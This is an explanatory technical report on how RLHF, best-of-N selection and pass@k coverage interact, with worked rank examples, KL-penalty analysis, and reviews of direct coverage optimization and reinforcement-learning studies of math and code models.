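# Training language models for the selection step applied at inference

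## What do RLHF, best-of-N selection and coverage mean?

Language models produce text by sampling, so a model given the same prompt twice will usually return two different responses, and one will often be better than the other. Many systems exploit this by drawing several responses and keeping one. Standard fine-tuning optimizes a model for the quality of a single response. Selection-aware training instead fine-tunes it for sampling and selection together.

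The selector is the component that picks the response, and its form depends on the task. For dialogue or summaries, it is normally a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this use of a reward model as reranking. For code, the selector can be a set of unit tests that each candidate program passes or fails. For mathematics, it is a verifier. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which judge the final result, from process reward models, which judge the reasoning that led to it.

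The gains can be large. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem and unit tests to pick out a working program.

### The RLHF objective and its solution

A policy, written π, is a language model seen as a probability distribution: for each prompt x it gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a model that has already learned to imitate good demonstrations. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to the comparisons, so that a higher score means a response people are more likely to prefer. Training then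 looks for the policy that maximizes, on average over prompts,

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π.

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favors responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The coefficient β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

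There are two reasons to penalize divergence from the original model. A model that diverges only slightly largely keeps the abilities it had before, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out. And a policy that drifts far may exploit errors in the reward model, which is only an estimate of what people want.

The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation, and define

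π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π_β. So π_β, the RLHF optimum, is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

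Suppose a prompt has just two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimum gives the better response a probability of 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 0.5, and more than 0.9999 at β = 0.1. With no penalty, the optimum would put all the probability on the top-scoring response, which is why *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) calls KL regularization a prerequisite for non-degenerate solutions. The paper also notes that the common training algorithms differ mainly in how they approach π_β. For example, PPO (proximal policy optimization) follows estimated gradients of the objective, while DPO (direct preference optimization) fits the policy to the formula directly.

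### Win rate and calibrated reward

Adding a constant to every reward leaves π_β unchanged, because Z cancels it, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reward model's scores have no natural unit, and a two-point gap may be large on one prompt and trivial on another. Researchers therefore often compare two policies by how often one's response beats the other's.

The standard win rate of a policy is the probability that one response from it gets a higher reward than one response from the reference policy to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. The reference policy scores 0.5 against itself. The inference-time win rate is the win rate after both policies go through the same selection procedure. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to maximize this inference-time win rate.

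The calibrated reward C(y) of a single response is its percentile rank, meaning the share of the reference policy's own responses to that prompt that it beats, again with ties counting half. If the reference policy gives three possible responses, in rising order of reward, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the worst has a calibrated reward of 0.25 because it beats nothing and ties half the time. The middle one gets 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, and the best gets 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Any change to the reward model that preserves the order of the responses leaves these numbers the same. The standard win rate of any policy is the average calibrated reward of its responses.

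If there are no ties, the calibrated reward of a random response from the reference policy is uniform on [0, 1]. Strictly, this requires a continuum of possible responses, each with its own reward. The proof is short:

1. Choose any u between 0 and 1, and let y_u be the response whose calibrated reward is exactly u.
2. A random reference response y has C(y) ≤ u exactly when r(y) ≤ r(y_u).
3. The probability of that event is the share of reference responses that y_u beats, which is u by the definition of y_u.

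A tenth of a class always falls in the bottom tenth of its own marks, whether the exam was hard or easy. Likewise, rewards on this scale have the same distribution for every prompt and reward model, so a calculation done once on the interval [0, 1] holds for all of them.

Real models have finitely many responses, so the calibrated reward takes only finitely many values. In the three-response example, these are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9. The uniform approximation is good when each response is very unlikely, as is usual for long answers. It is much worse for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?", where one phrasing may have a large share of the probability.

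### What best-of-N does to a policy

Best-of-N draws N independent responses from a policy π and returns the one that the selector scores highest. The output follows a new distribution, and with no ties its density is easy to derive. Let C(y) now be the rank of y among responses from π itself. One sample scores no higher than y with probability C(y), so all N do with probability C(y)^N. That is the cumulative distribution of the winner's rank. Its derivative with respect to the rank is N · C(y)^(N−1), and since the rank of a single sample from π is uniform, the density of the output is

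N · π(y) · C(y)^(N−1).

In the formula, the factor N appears because any of the N draws may be the winner y, and C(y)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 all score below it. For N = 4, selection multiplies the density of the best responses by 4 and that of a median response by 0.5, and it nearly eliminates the worst responses. In worst-of-N, the lowest-scoring response is the one that counts, as when an attacker keeps trying until a model misbehaves. The density is then N · π(y) · (1 − C(y))^(N−1).

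C is the rank under the policy that generates the samples. When that is the reference policy, C is the calibrated reward. Training changes the policy and therefore the ranks, so a response that was exceptional before training may be ordinary afterward.

For finitely many responses with distinct rewards, Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-N selects y. It is the probability that one sample scores at most r(y), raised to the power N, minus the probability that one sample scores less than r(y), also raised to the power N. In the three-response example, best-of-4 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59.

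They also prove that best-of-N sampling from the reference policy wins against a single reference response at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The comparison involves N + 1 responses from the same policy, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. Without ties, each response is equally likely to be the highest-scoring one, so best-of-N has it with probability N/(N + 1). Best-of-4 therefore has a win rate of at most 0.80, and in the three-response example, which has ties, the win rate is 0.77.

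### Coverage: pass@k and max@k

When a response is either right or wrong, pass@k, also called coverage, is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. If a single sample solves a problem with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score is the average over problems. For graded rewards, the counterpart is max@k, which *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) defines as the expected value of the highest reward among k samples. The two measures are equal when the reward is 0 or 1, and at k = 1 both equal the expected reward of a single sample.

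Because p is unknown, pass@k has to be estimated from samples. Substituting the observed success rate for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues popularized an unbiased estimator. It takes n ≥ k samples, of which c are correct, and computes the share of all k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct sample, 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k). With 2 correct samples out of 10 and k = 4, this gives 0.67, while the biased formula gives 0.59.

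A model can have higher average accuracy than another but lower coverage. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Model A solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second, so its average accuracy is 0.45. Model B solves each with probability 0.4, so its average accuracy is only 0.4, but with enough independent samples it will probably solve both problems, while Model A can solve only the first.

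| Samples per problem (k) | Model A, pass@k | Model B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A is ahead with one sample but behind with two, because more attempts barely help on a problem it nearly always solves and don't help on one it can never solve. The reversal can also happen when no solve rate is exactly zero and the average accuracies are far apart. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems, in which one set of solve rates is 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 and the other is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set averages 53% and the second 13%. The second set overtakes the first at roughly 20 samples according to the paper, and at 11 by the formula above.

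Chen and colleagues measured a similar effect in one mid-sized Codex model. The best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Samples drawn at 0.8 were more varied and individually less likely to be correct, but a set of 100 was more likely to include a correct one.

Coverage is the upper limit on the accuracy that selection can reach. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) note in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* that best-of-N is equivalent to pass@N when the selector is the ground truth. They keep the selector's score separate from the true reward because the two can differ. For example, Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5%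 when the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token was picked, and 77.5% when a sample that passed the unit tests was picked.

### Selection-aware training and best-of-N distillation

Two lines of work incorporate best-of-N into training, and their names are easy to confuse. They differ in how many samples the trained model generates at inference.

Best-of-N distillation trains a policy so that one sample from it resembles the output of best-of-N on the reference policy. The target is the density derived above, N · π_ref(y) · C(y)^(N−1), which is also the RLHF optimum for the reward log C(y) with β = 1/(N − 1). At deployment the model generates one response without a selector, so each request requires about 1/N as much generation as best-of-N.

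In selection-aware training, the deployed system still draws N samples and picks one, and training maximizes the reward of the selected response. Chow and colleagues call this inference-aware fine-tuning and use the example of a mathematics problem to explain the motive. If a model is allowed several attempts at the problem, training it to explore diverse strategies may be better than having it produce only its best attempt each time.

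The two goals can favor different models. Model A in the table is better for someone who will draw a single response, while model B is better for someone who will draw four and can recognize a correct answer. Standard RLHF, like distillation, suits the single-response case, because its objective scores responses one at a time. The policy that maximizes this objective is generally not the best one for drawing several responses and selecting among them.

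## Why does the RLHF optimum stop being optimal once the best of several samples is kept?

Suppose a developer can train a model only up to a fixed KL divergence from the reference policy and will deploy it with best-of-N. Within that limit, the policy with the highest standard win rate is generally not the one with the highest inference-time win rate. Training for the standard win rate therefore gives up some performance after selection, even if the training works perfectly and the reward model is right.

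When best-of-N is applied to both policies, the policy with the highest standard win rate will normally still beat the reference policy, but by a smaller margin than another policy at the same distance from it would.

RLHF usually uses a penalty β instead of a budget, but *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) notes that the solution has the same exponential form either way. A tighter budget corresponds to a larger β.

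The version of RLHF considered below uses the calibrated reward, so it finds the policy with the highest standard win rate for its budget. With a raw reward model, the result after selection could be better or worse, depending on how the scores are spaced.

### How selection changes the value of a response

Expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses, so it is linear in the policy. Moving 1% of the probability from a response with reward 2 to one with reward 5 raises the expected reward by 0.03, however the other 99% is distributed. The expected reward of an equal mixture of two policies is the average of their expected rewards.

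Neither property survives best-of-N. If one sample from the policy scores at most r with probability C(r), the selected response does so with probability C(r)^N. With rewards from 0 to r_max, its expected reward is therefore

r_max − ∫ C(r)^N dr, with r from 0 to r_max.

C(r) is linear in the policy, but its Nth power is not. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, differentiate this expression to find the value of a little extra probability on any response. By their formula, moving a small amount of probability from a response with reward a to one with a higher reward b is worth, per unit of probability moved,

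∫ N · C(r)^(N−1) dr, with r from a to b.

For N = 1 this is b − a. For N = 4, each small increase in reward has a weight of 4 · C(r)³, which is 0.004 at the policy's 10th percentile, 0.5 at its median and almost 4 at the top. The weight is low near the bottom because a better sample changes the output only if the other three samples all score lower, which is rare there.

When the reward is the rank u and only one sample is drawn, moving probability from rank 0.2 to rank 0.5 is worth 0.3 per unit, the same as moving it from 0.7 to 1. With best-of-4 at the reference policy, where C(u) = u, the lower move is worth 0.5⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 0.06 and the upper one 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. But these values depend on the policy. The upper move is worth only 0.21 if 57.75% of the policy's responses are spread evenly over the top tenth and the rest evenly below, because another of the four samples will probably be in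 the top tenth anyway. A fixed score for each response can therefore match these values at only one policy, and InfAlign builds its changed reward around that policy.

Takakura and colleagues also prove that the expected reward after best-of-N is concave in the policy, meaning that a mixture of two policies scores at least the average of their scores. This follows from the formula above, where the convex function x^N enters with a minus sign. Variety therefore helps under best-of-N. Under worst-of-N, the expected reward is the integral of (1 − C(r))^N, which is convex, so a mixture scores at most the average and variety hurts.

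### An example with ranks

A simple example, calculated for this report rather than taken from published work, shows the size of the effect. The example represents each response by its rank u between 0 and 1, with a reference policy that is uniform over u and a KL budget of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A policy that discards the worse half of the reference policy's responses and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged uses exactly this budget, because it doubles the density of every response it keeps.

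This section compares three policies. The first is the top-half policy. The second is the RLHF optimum for win rate at β = 0.19, whose density is proportional to exp(5.262u). The third, the top-tenth policy, is the deliberately crude one just mentioned, which spreads 57.75% of its probability evenly over the top tenth of ranks and 42.25% evenly over the other nine-tenths.

Let F(u) be the probability that one sample from the trained policy ranks at or below u. After selection this becomes F(u)^N, and the reference policy's selected response has density N · u^(N−1). The trained policy loses when its response ranks below the reference policy's, so

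inference-time win rate = 1 − N ∫ F(u)^N · u^(N−1) du, with u from 0 to 1.

Balashankar and colleagues derive the same formula. At N = 1 it gives the average rank, which is the standard win rate.

For the RLHF optimum, F(u) = (e^(5.262u) − 1) / (e^5.262 − 1). The average rank is 0.815, and the KL divergence is 5.262 × 0.815 − ln((e^5.262 − 1)/5.262), which is 0.693 if the average rank is left unrounded. For N = 4 the integral is 0.0411, so the win rate is 1 − 4 × 0.0411 = 0.836.

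The top-tenth policy has a density of 5.775 above rank 0.9 and 0.469 below it. Its KL divergence is 0.5775 × ln 5.775 + 0.4225 × ln 0.469 = 0.693, and its average rank is 0.5775 × 0.95 + 0.4225 × 0.45 = 0.739. For N = 4, ranks below 0.9 contribute 0.0026 to the integral and ranks above it contribute 0.0315, which gives a win rate of 0.864.

In the table, both the trained policy and the reference policy go through the procedure named at the top of the column.

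| Policy (KL = 0.693) | One sample | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.836 | 0.933 |
| Top-tenth policy | 0.739 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.701 |
| Top-half policy | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.969 |

The top-tenth policy does much worse than the RLHF optimum on one sample but better on best-of-4. Four samples from it include at least one top-tenth response 97% of the time, against 88% for the RLHF optimum. However, 23% of its samples are worse than the reference policy's median, against 7% for the RLHF optimum. This lowers its performance considerably when only one sample is drawn, but four samples all fall below the median only 0.3% of the time.

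The top-half policy uses its whole budget to eliminate responses that best-of-4 would nearly always have discarded. If K of the reference policy's four samples land in the top half, the top-half policy has the best response with probability 4/(4 + K), and averaging over K gives its win rate of 0.687. Yet this policy is the strongest of the three under worst-of-4, where a single bad response decides the outcome.

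The top-tenth policy beats the RLHF optimum on best-of-4 by 2.8 percentage points, so the RLHF optimum still gets most of the available improvement over 0.5. At N = 2, the RLHF optimum is slightly ahead. The top-tenth policy isn't optimal for best-of-4 either, since its density jumps at rank 0.9 and the true optimum is smooth. Balashankar and colleagues computed curves of win rate against KL divergence for several policies of this kind and found that RLHF on the calibrated reward falls short of the best curve for both best-of-2 and best-of-4.

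### When the mismatch disappears

If there is no budget and the reward is correct, a policy that always gives the best answer gets the highest possible score, whether we take one sample or keep the best of N, since N copies of the best answer are as good as one. Selection therefore doesn't change which policy is optimal.

The two optima also coincide if the KL budget is large enough. A policy that always gives one particular answer has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference policy, where p is the reference policy's probability of that answer. If p is 0.2, the divergence is 1.61, so any budget above that is large enough. For a long answer with a probability of 10^−20, the divergence is 46, so the budget will usually bind when answers are long.

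The mismatch also disappears when responses are either right or wrong and each prompt has its own budget. Only the total probability p of a correct response then matters. The chance that at least one of N samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises with p for every N, so the policy with the highest p is best for any number of samples. The rank example depends on graded rewards, where a policy can trade reliably good responses for occasionally excellent ones.

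A mismatch therefore occurs only when something, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always giving the best answer.

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa et al., 2026) shows how this can put pass@k and pass@1 in conflict. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). The two gradients point the same way on any single prompt, but the multiplier changes how much each prompt counts in the average. For k = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a prompt solved 10% of the time and less than a millionth for one solved 90% of the time. Training for pass@8 can therefore lower pass@1 if updates that help on hard prompts hurt on easy ones.

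Barakat and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, for 500 steps on pass@8 and tested it on 500 held-out problems. Over five runs, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from 0.03 to −0.25. They trained only about 2.6 million added parameters, and the conflict might be milder with more trainable parameters.

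Balashankar and colleagues object that the selection-aware fine-tuning method of Chow and colleagues has no KL penalty, which makes its optimal solution degenerate. They are right about the ideal optimum, where the policy always gives a best answer. But a real network with shared weights may never reach that optimum, so the number of samples can still affect what it should learn. The case without a KL penalty matters because some recent reinforcement learning methods for reasoning drop the penalty, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

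Suppose users ask which weekday 3/4/2026 falls on, and 60% of them mean March 4 while 40% mean April 3. If each response covers only one date and users see a single response, the best policy is to always answer for March 4, which satisfies 60% of users. If each user instead sees two independent samples and picks the right one, a policy that answers for March 4 with probability 0.6 satisfies 84% of the users who mean March and 64% of those who mean April, or 76% overall. Always answering for March 4 still satisfies only 60%. Variety helps here, even without a KL penalty, because the user selecting the response knows which date they meant and the model doesn't. It brings no such benefit if the selector has the same information and the same errors as the reward used in training.

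Several conflicting rewards have a similar effect, and Takakura and colleagues give an example in which the mismatch appears even at β = 0.

### Which distribution should the KL penalty bind?

InfAlign penalizes the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy before selection. Users see only the selected output, so the penalty could instead compare the two policies' outputs after selection.

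Balashankar and colleagues point out that this would turn the problem into standard alignment through a change of variables. In the rank example, the change works as follows:

1. Rank the reference policy's selected responses among themselves. On this new scale they are uniform again.
2. Choose any cumulative distribution G for the trained policy's selected output. A policy with F = G^(1/N) produces it, so every distribution is attainable.
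3. Both the win rate and the penalty now depend only on G, in exactly the form they have for a single sample.

A budget of ln 2 would then allow a best-of-4 win rate of at most 0.815. The RLHF optimum and the top-tenth policy both exceed that rate, so both would be over budget. Training would still need some adjustment for selection, because the selected output has the familiar exponential form and the policy that produces it is not the ordinary RLHF optimum.

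Another option is to compare the selected output with a single unselected response from the reference policy. Selection alone then uses part of the divergence budget. The divergence of best-of-N from the policy it samples is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a bound that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) attributes to two earlier papers. For N = 4 this bound is 0.636, so selection could use most of a budget of ln 2 before any training.

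Balashankar and colleagues argue for penalizing the trained policy itself because people use one model in many ways, and it should stay suitable for all of them, including those with a different selection procedure or none. For example, an attacker may draw N responses and keep the least safe one, while other users rely on the same model for step-by-step reasoning. A penalty on the selected output would protect only the use with that selection procedure.

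They support this with a proof for log-linear models, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalizing term. According to the theorem, maximizing reward with a KL penalty has the same solution as training on the reward and the original demonstration data together. However, the proof is flawed because the penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained policy's responses, but they expand it with the formula for KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses. The result does hold if the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is the natural match for training on demonstrations.

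The two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal when the policy has changed little from the reference policy, but they can differ greatly otherwise. All three policies in the table have KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.693, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 0.505 for the top-tenth policy, 0.965 for the RLHF optimum, and infinite for the top-half policy. It is infinite because the top-half policy never gives half of the responses that the reference policy gives.

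Research on forgetting has also mostly measured KL(π_ref ‖ π). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured how far its scores fell on unrelated benchmarks. The divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted the drop with an R² of 0.71. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, R² was 0.96. They also worked out which training labels for the toy task would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. Training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the divergence matters and not just the training method.

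Other results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. KL divergence looks like a useful but rough guide to forgetting. If forgetting depends on the direction of KL divergence used in these studies, the top-tenth policy could harm the model's other abilities less than the RLHF optimum does, but that would need testing on real models.

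*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the full KL divergence into three parts that measure changes in the total probability of correct responses, the relative probabilities among correct responses, and the relative probabilities among incorrect responses. Its method, CoKL, penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities among correct responses.

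If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and β = 0.5, the RLHF optimum for a reward of 1 or 0 is right only 65% of the time. The ideal CoKL solution is right every time and keeps the original mix of correct responses, so best-of-N would not improve accuracy on those prompts. But the method requires every response to be classified as correct or incorrect. For graded scores, the paper suggests a threshold, and CoKL would then penalize any shift from good responses above the threshold to excellent ones, even though that shift raises the best-of-4 win rate in the rank example.

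## Do models trained in the standard way lose ground under selection in practice?

Models trained in the standard way often lose ground if the system draws hundreds of samples and the selector never makes a mistake. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k, sometimes to below its value before training. With only a few samples, the trained model usually still does better than the original. Most of the evidence assumes a perfect selector, which few deployed systems have.

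### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Its standard loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the example answer. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They measured its coverage on another 500 MATH problems after each of four epochs, or passes through the training data.

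| Epochs | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A developer who planned to draw 256 samples would have done best to stop training after the first epoch. The larger Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so some of the coverage at thousands of samples probably comes from lucky guesses, and some of the coverage lost with further training may have come from guesses too.

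The conflict between pass@1 and pass@256 arises on new problems, where the model can't always answer correctly. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that the probability of the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token, rose during training. By the end, only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct. Extra samples help little when a highly confident answer is wrong. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9999, 256 samples include the right one at most about 2.5% of the time.

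They also prove bounds on how much probability the best policy for pass@N can put on its top answer, assuming that the answers it favors are more often right. The bounds fall as N grows. In the weekday example, where 60% of users mean March 4, the best policy gives that answer with probability 1 if users see one sample, 0.6 if they see two, and 0.53 if they see four.

Easy problems contribute to the overconfidence. MATH grades its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. Late in the first epoch, further training on level-1 problems already reduced test-set coverage at N = 256, and training on level-2 problems no longer improved it.

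The effect was much milder when the model learned from worked solutions and reasoned before answering. Its pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, and was still 60.9% after five. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 103,000 mathematics problems raised pass@256 or left it level with the base model's on all six benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always reduce coverage, and the steep decline in the table may be specific to repeated training on answers without worked solutions.

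### Direct coverage optimization

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose to train on the quantity that matters after selection. Their loss, direct coverage optimization (DCO), is the negative log-probability that at least one of N samples gives the reference answer:

ℓ = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N).

For N = 1 this is cross-entropy. Its derivative with respect to p is −N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N), and the derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which DCO rescales the ordinary gradient:

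F = N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

F is close to 1 when p is far below 1/N and close to 0 when p is far above it. With N = 256, a hard problem with p = 0.001 has a 23% chance of being solved, and F is 0.88, so training on it continues almost as usual. An easier problem with p = 0.1 is practically certain to be solved, and F is less than a billionth. With N = 4, the same easier problem would have F = 0.85, because it has only a 34% chance of being solved in four tries.

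If many problems in a batch had a low weight, the model would have little to learn from, so the method replaces examples whose F is below a threshold. In the experiments with direct answers, DCO kept the model much less confident. The best model for a given number of test samples was one trained with a similar N. Models trained for a large N did worse with only a few samples.

Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer in worked solutions, so the answer's probability has to be estimated from samples. After five epochs, DCO with N = 64 reached a pass@64 of 64.3%, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy, but its pass@1 was lower, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%.

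Chen, Raventós and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, DCO on whole proofs raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to 38.7%. A variant that limits confidence at each proof step reached 39.5% at its best setting. Five models with different limits, including the cross-entropy model, together proved 43.6% of the theorems, while the cross-entropy model alone proved 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Five separately trained cross-entropy models would have been a stricter baseline, since they would also differ from one another.

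DCO needs a reference answer whose probability the model can compute or estimate. Policy gradients for pass@k have the same goal but need only a reward. Compute Aligned Training later extended the coverage loss to other selection procedures.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model's lead at large k

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model generates several responses to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The reward is normally 1 or 0.

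In theory, this should not reduce coverage. With such a reward, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β) on every prompt. At β = 0.5, p = 0.001 would rise to about 0.007, increasing pass@256 from 23% to 85%. If coverage falls in practice, training has not reached this optimum.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that open RL-trained models beat their base models with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. They tested mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six mathematics benchmarks, along with some models for code and visual problems. On one benchmark, Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME,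 a high-school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 given many tries, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

Released models differ from their base models in everything the developers did, so a controlled run shows the effect of training more clearly. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to the average of its group. They tested the model on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

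| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 with almost no loss of coverage. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Models trained with three of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems. The base model's lead therefore depends on how long training continues, and the paper's claim that base models consistently win at large k is stronger than its controlled experiments support.

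Two obvious remedies didn't solve the problem. Raising the RL-trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's helped only a little. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's lead. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems each model rarely solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. The base model's lead also appeared in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

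Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure practical usefulness. A learned selector benefits much less from rare successes than a perfect one. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns a random accepted answer. For a problem the model solves in 1% of samples, pass@256 is 92%, but the returned answer is right only 17% of the time. If RL raises the model's success rate on another problem from 30% to 60%, pass@256 stays at nearly 100%, while the accuracy of the returned answer rises from 90% to 97%. A model with lower pass@256 can therefore be better to deploy with such a selector.

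### Can reinforcement learning reach new problems?

Later work has narrowed the dispute. RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it also enables the model to solve some new ones. How many other problems the model becomes unable to solve depends on the training.

ProRL, a long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was an early counterexample. ProRL added a KL penalty, reset the reference policy from time to time, and reported that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, checked this question by question with at least 1,024 samples each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

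Large improvements at pass@1 often disappeared with more samples. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 96% with one sample and the base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 samples. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of samples tried.

A question counts as solved if even one of thousands of responses is correct, so chance will produce some gains and some losses, but it is unlikely to produce more than three losses for every gain. The imbalance was far smaller in two 14-billion-parameter models from other developers. Out of 2,950 questions, one model gained 8 and the other gained 16, while each lost 23. These models were also trained differently, so it is unclear whether size was the reason.

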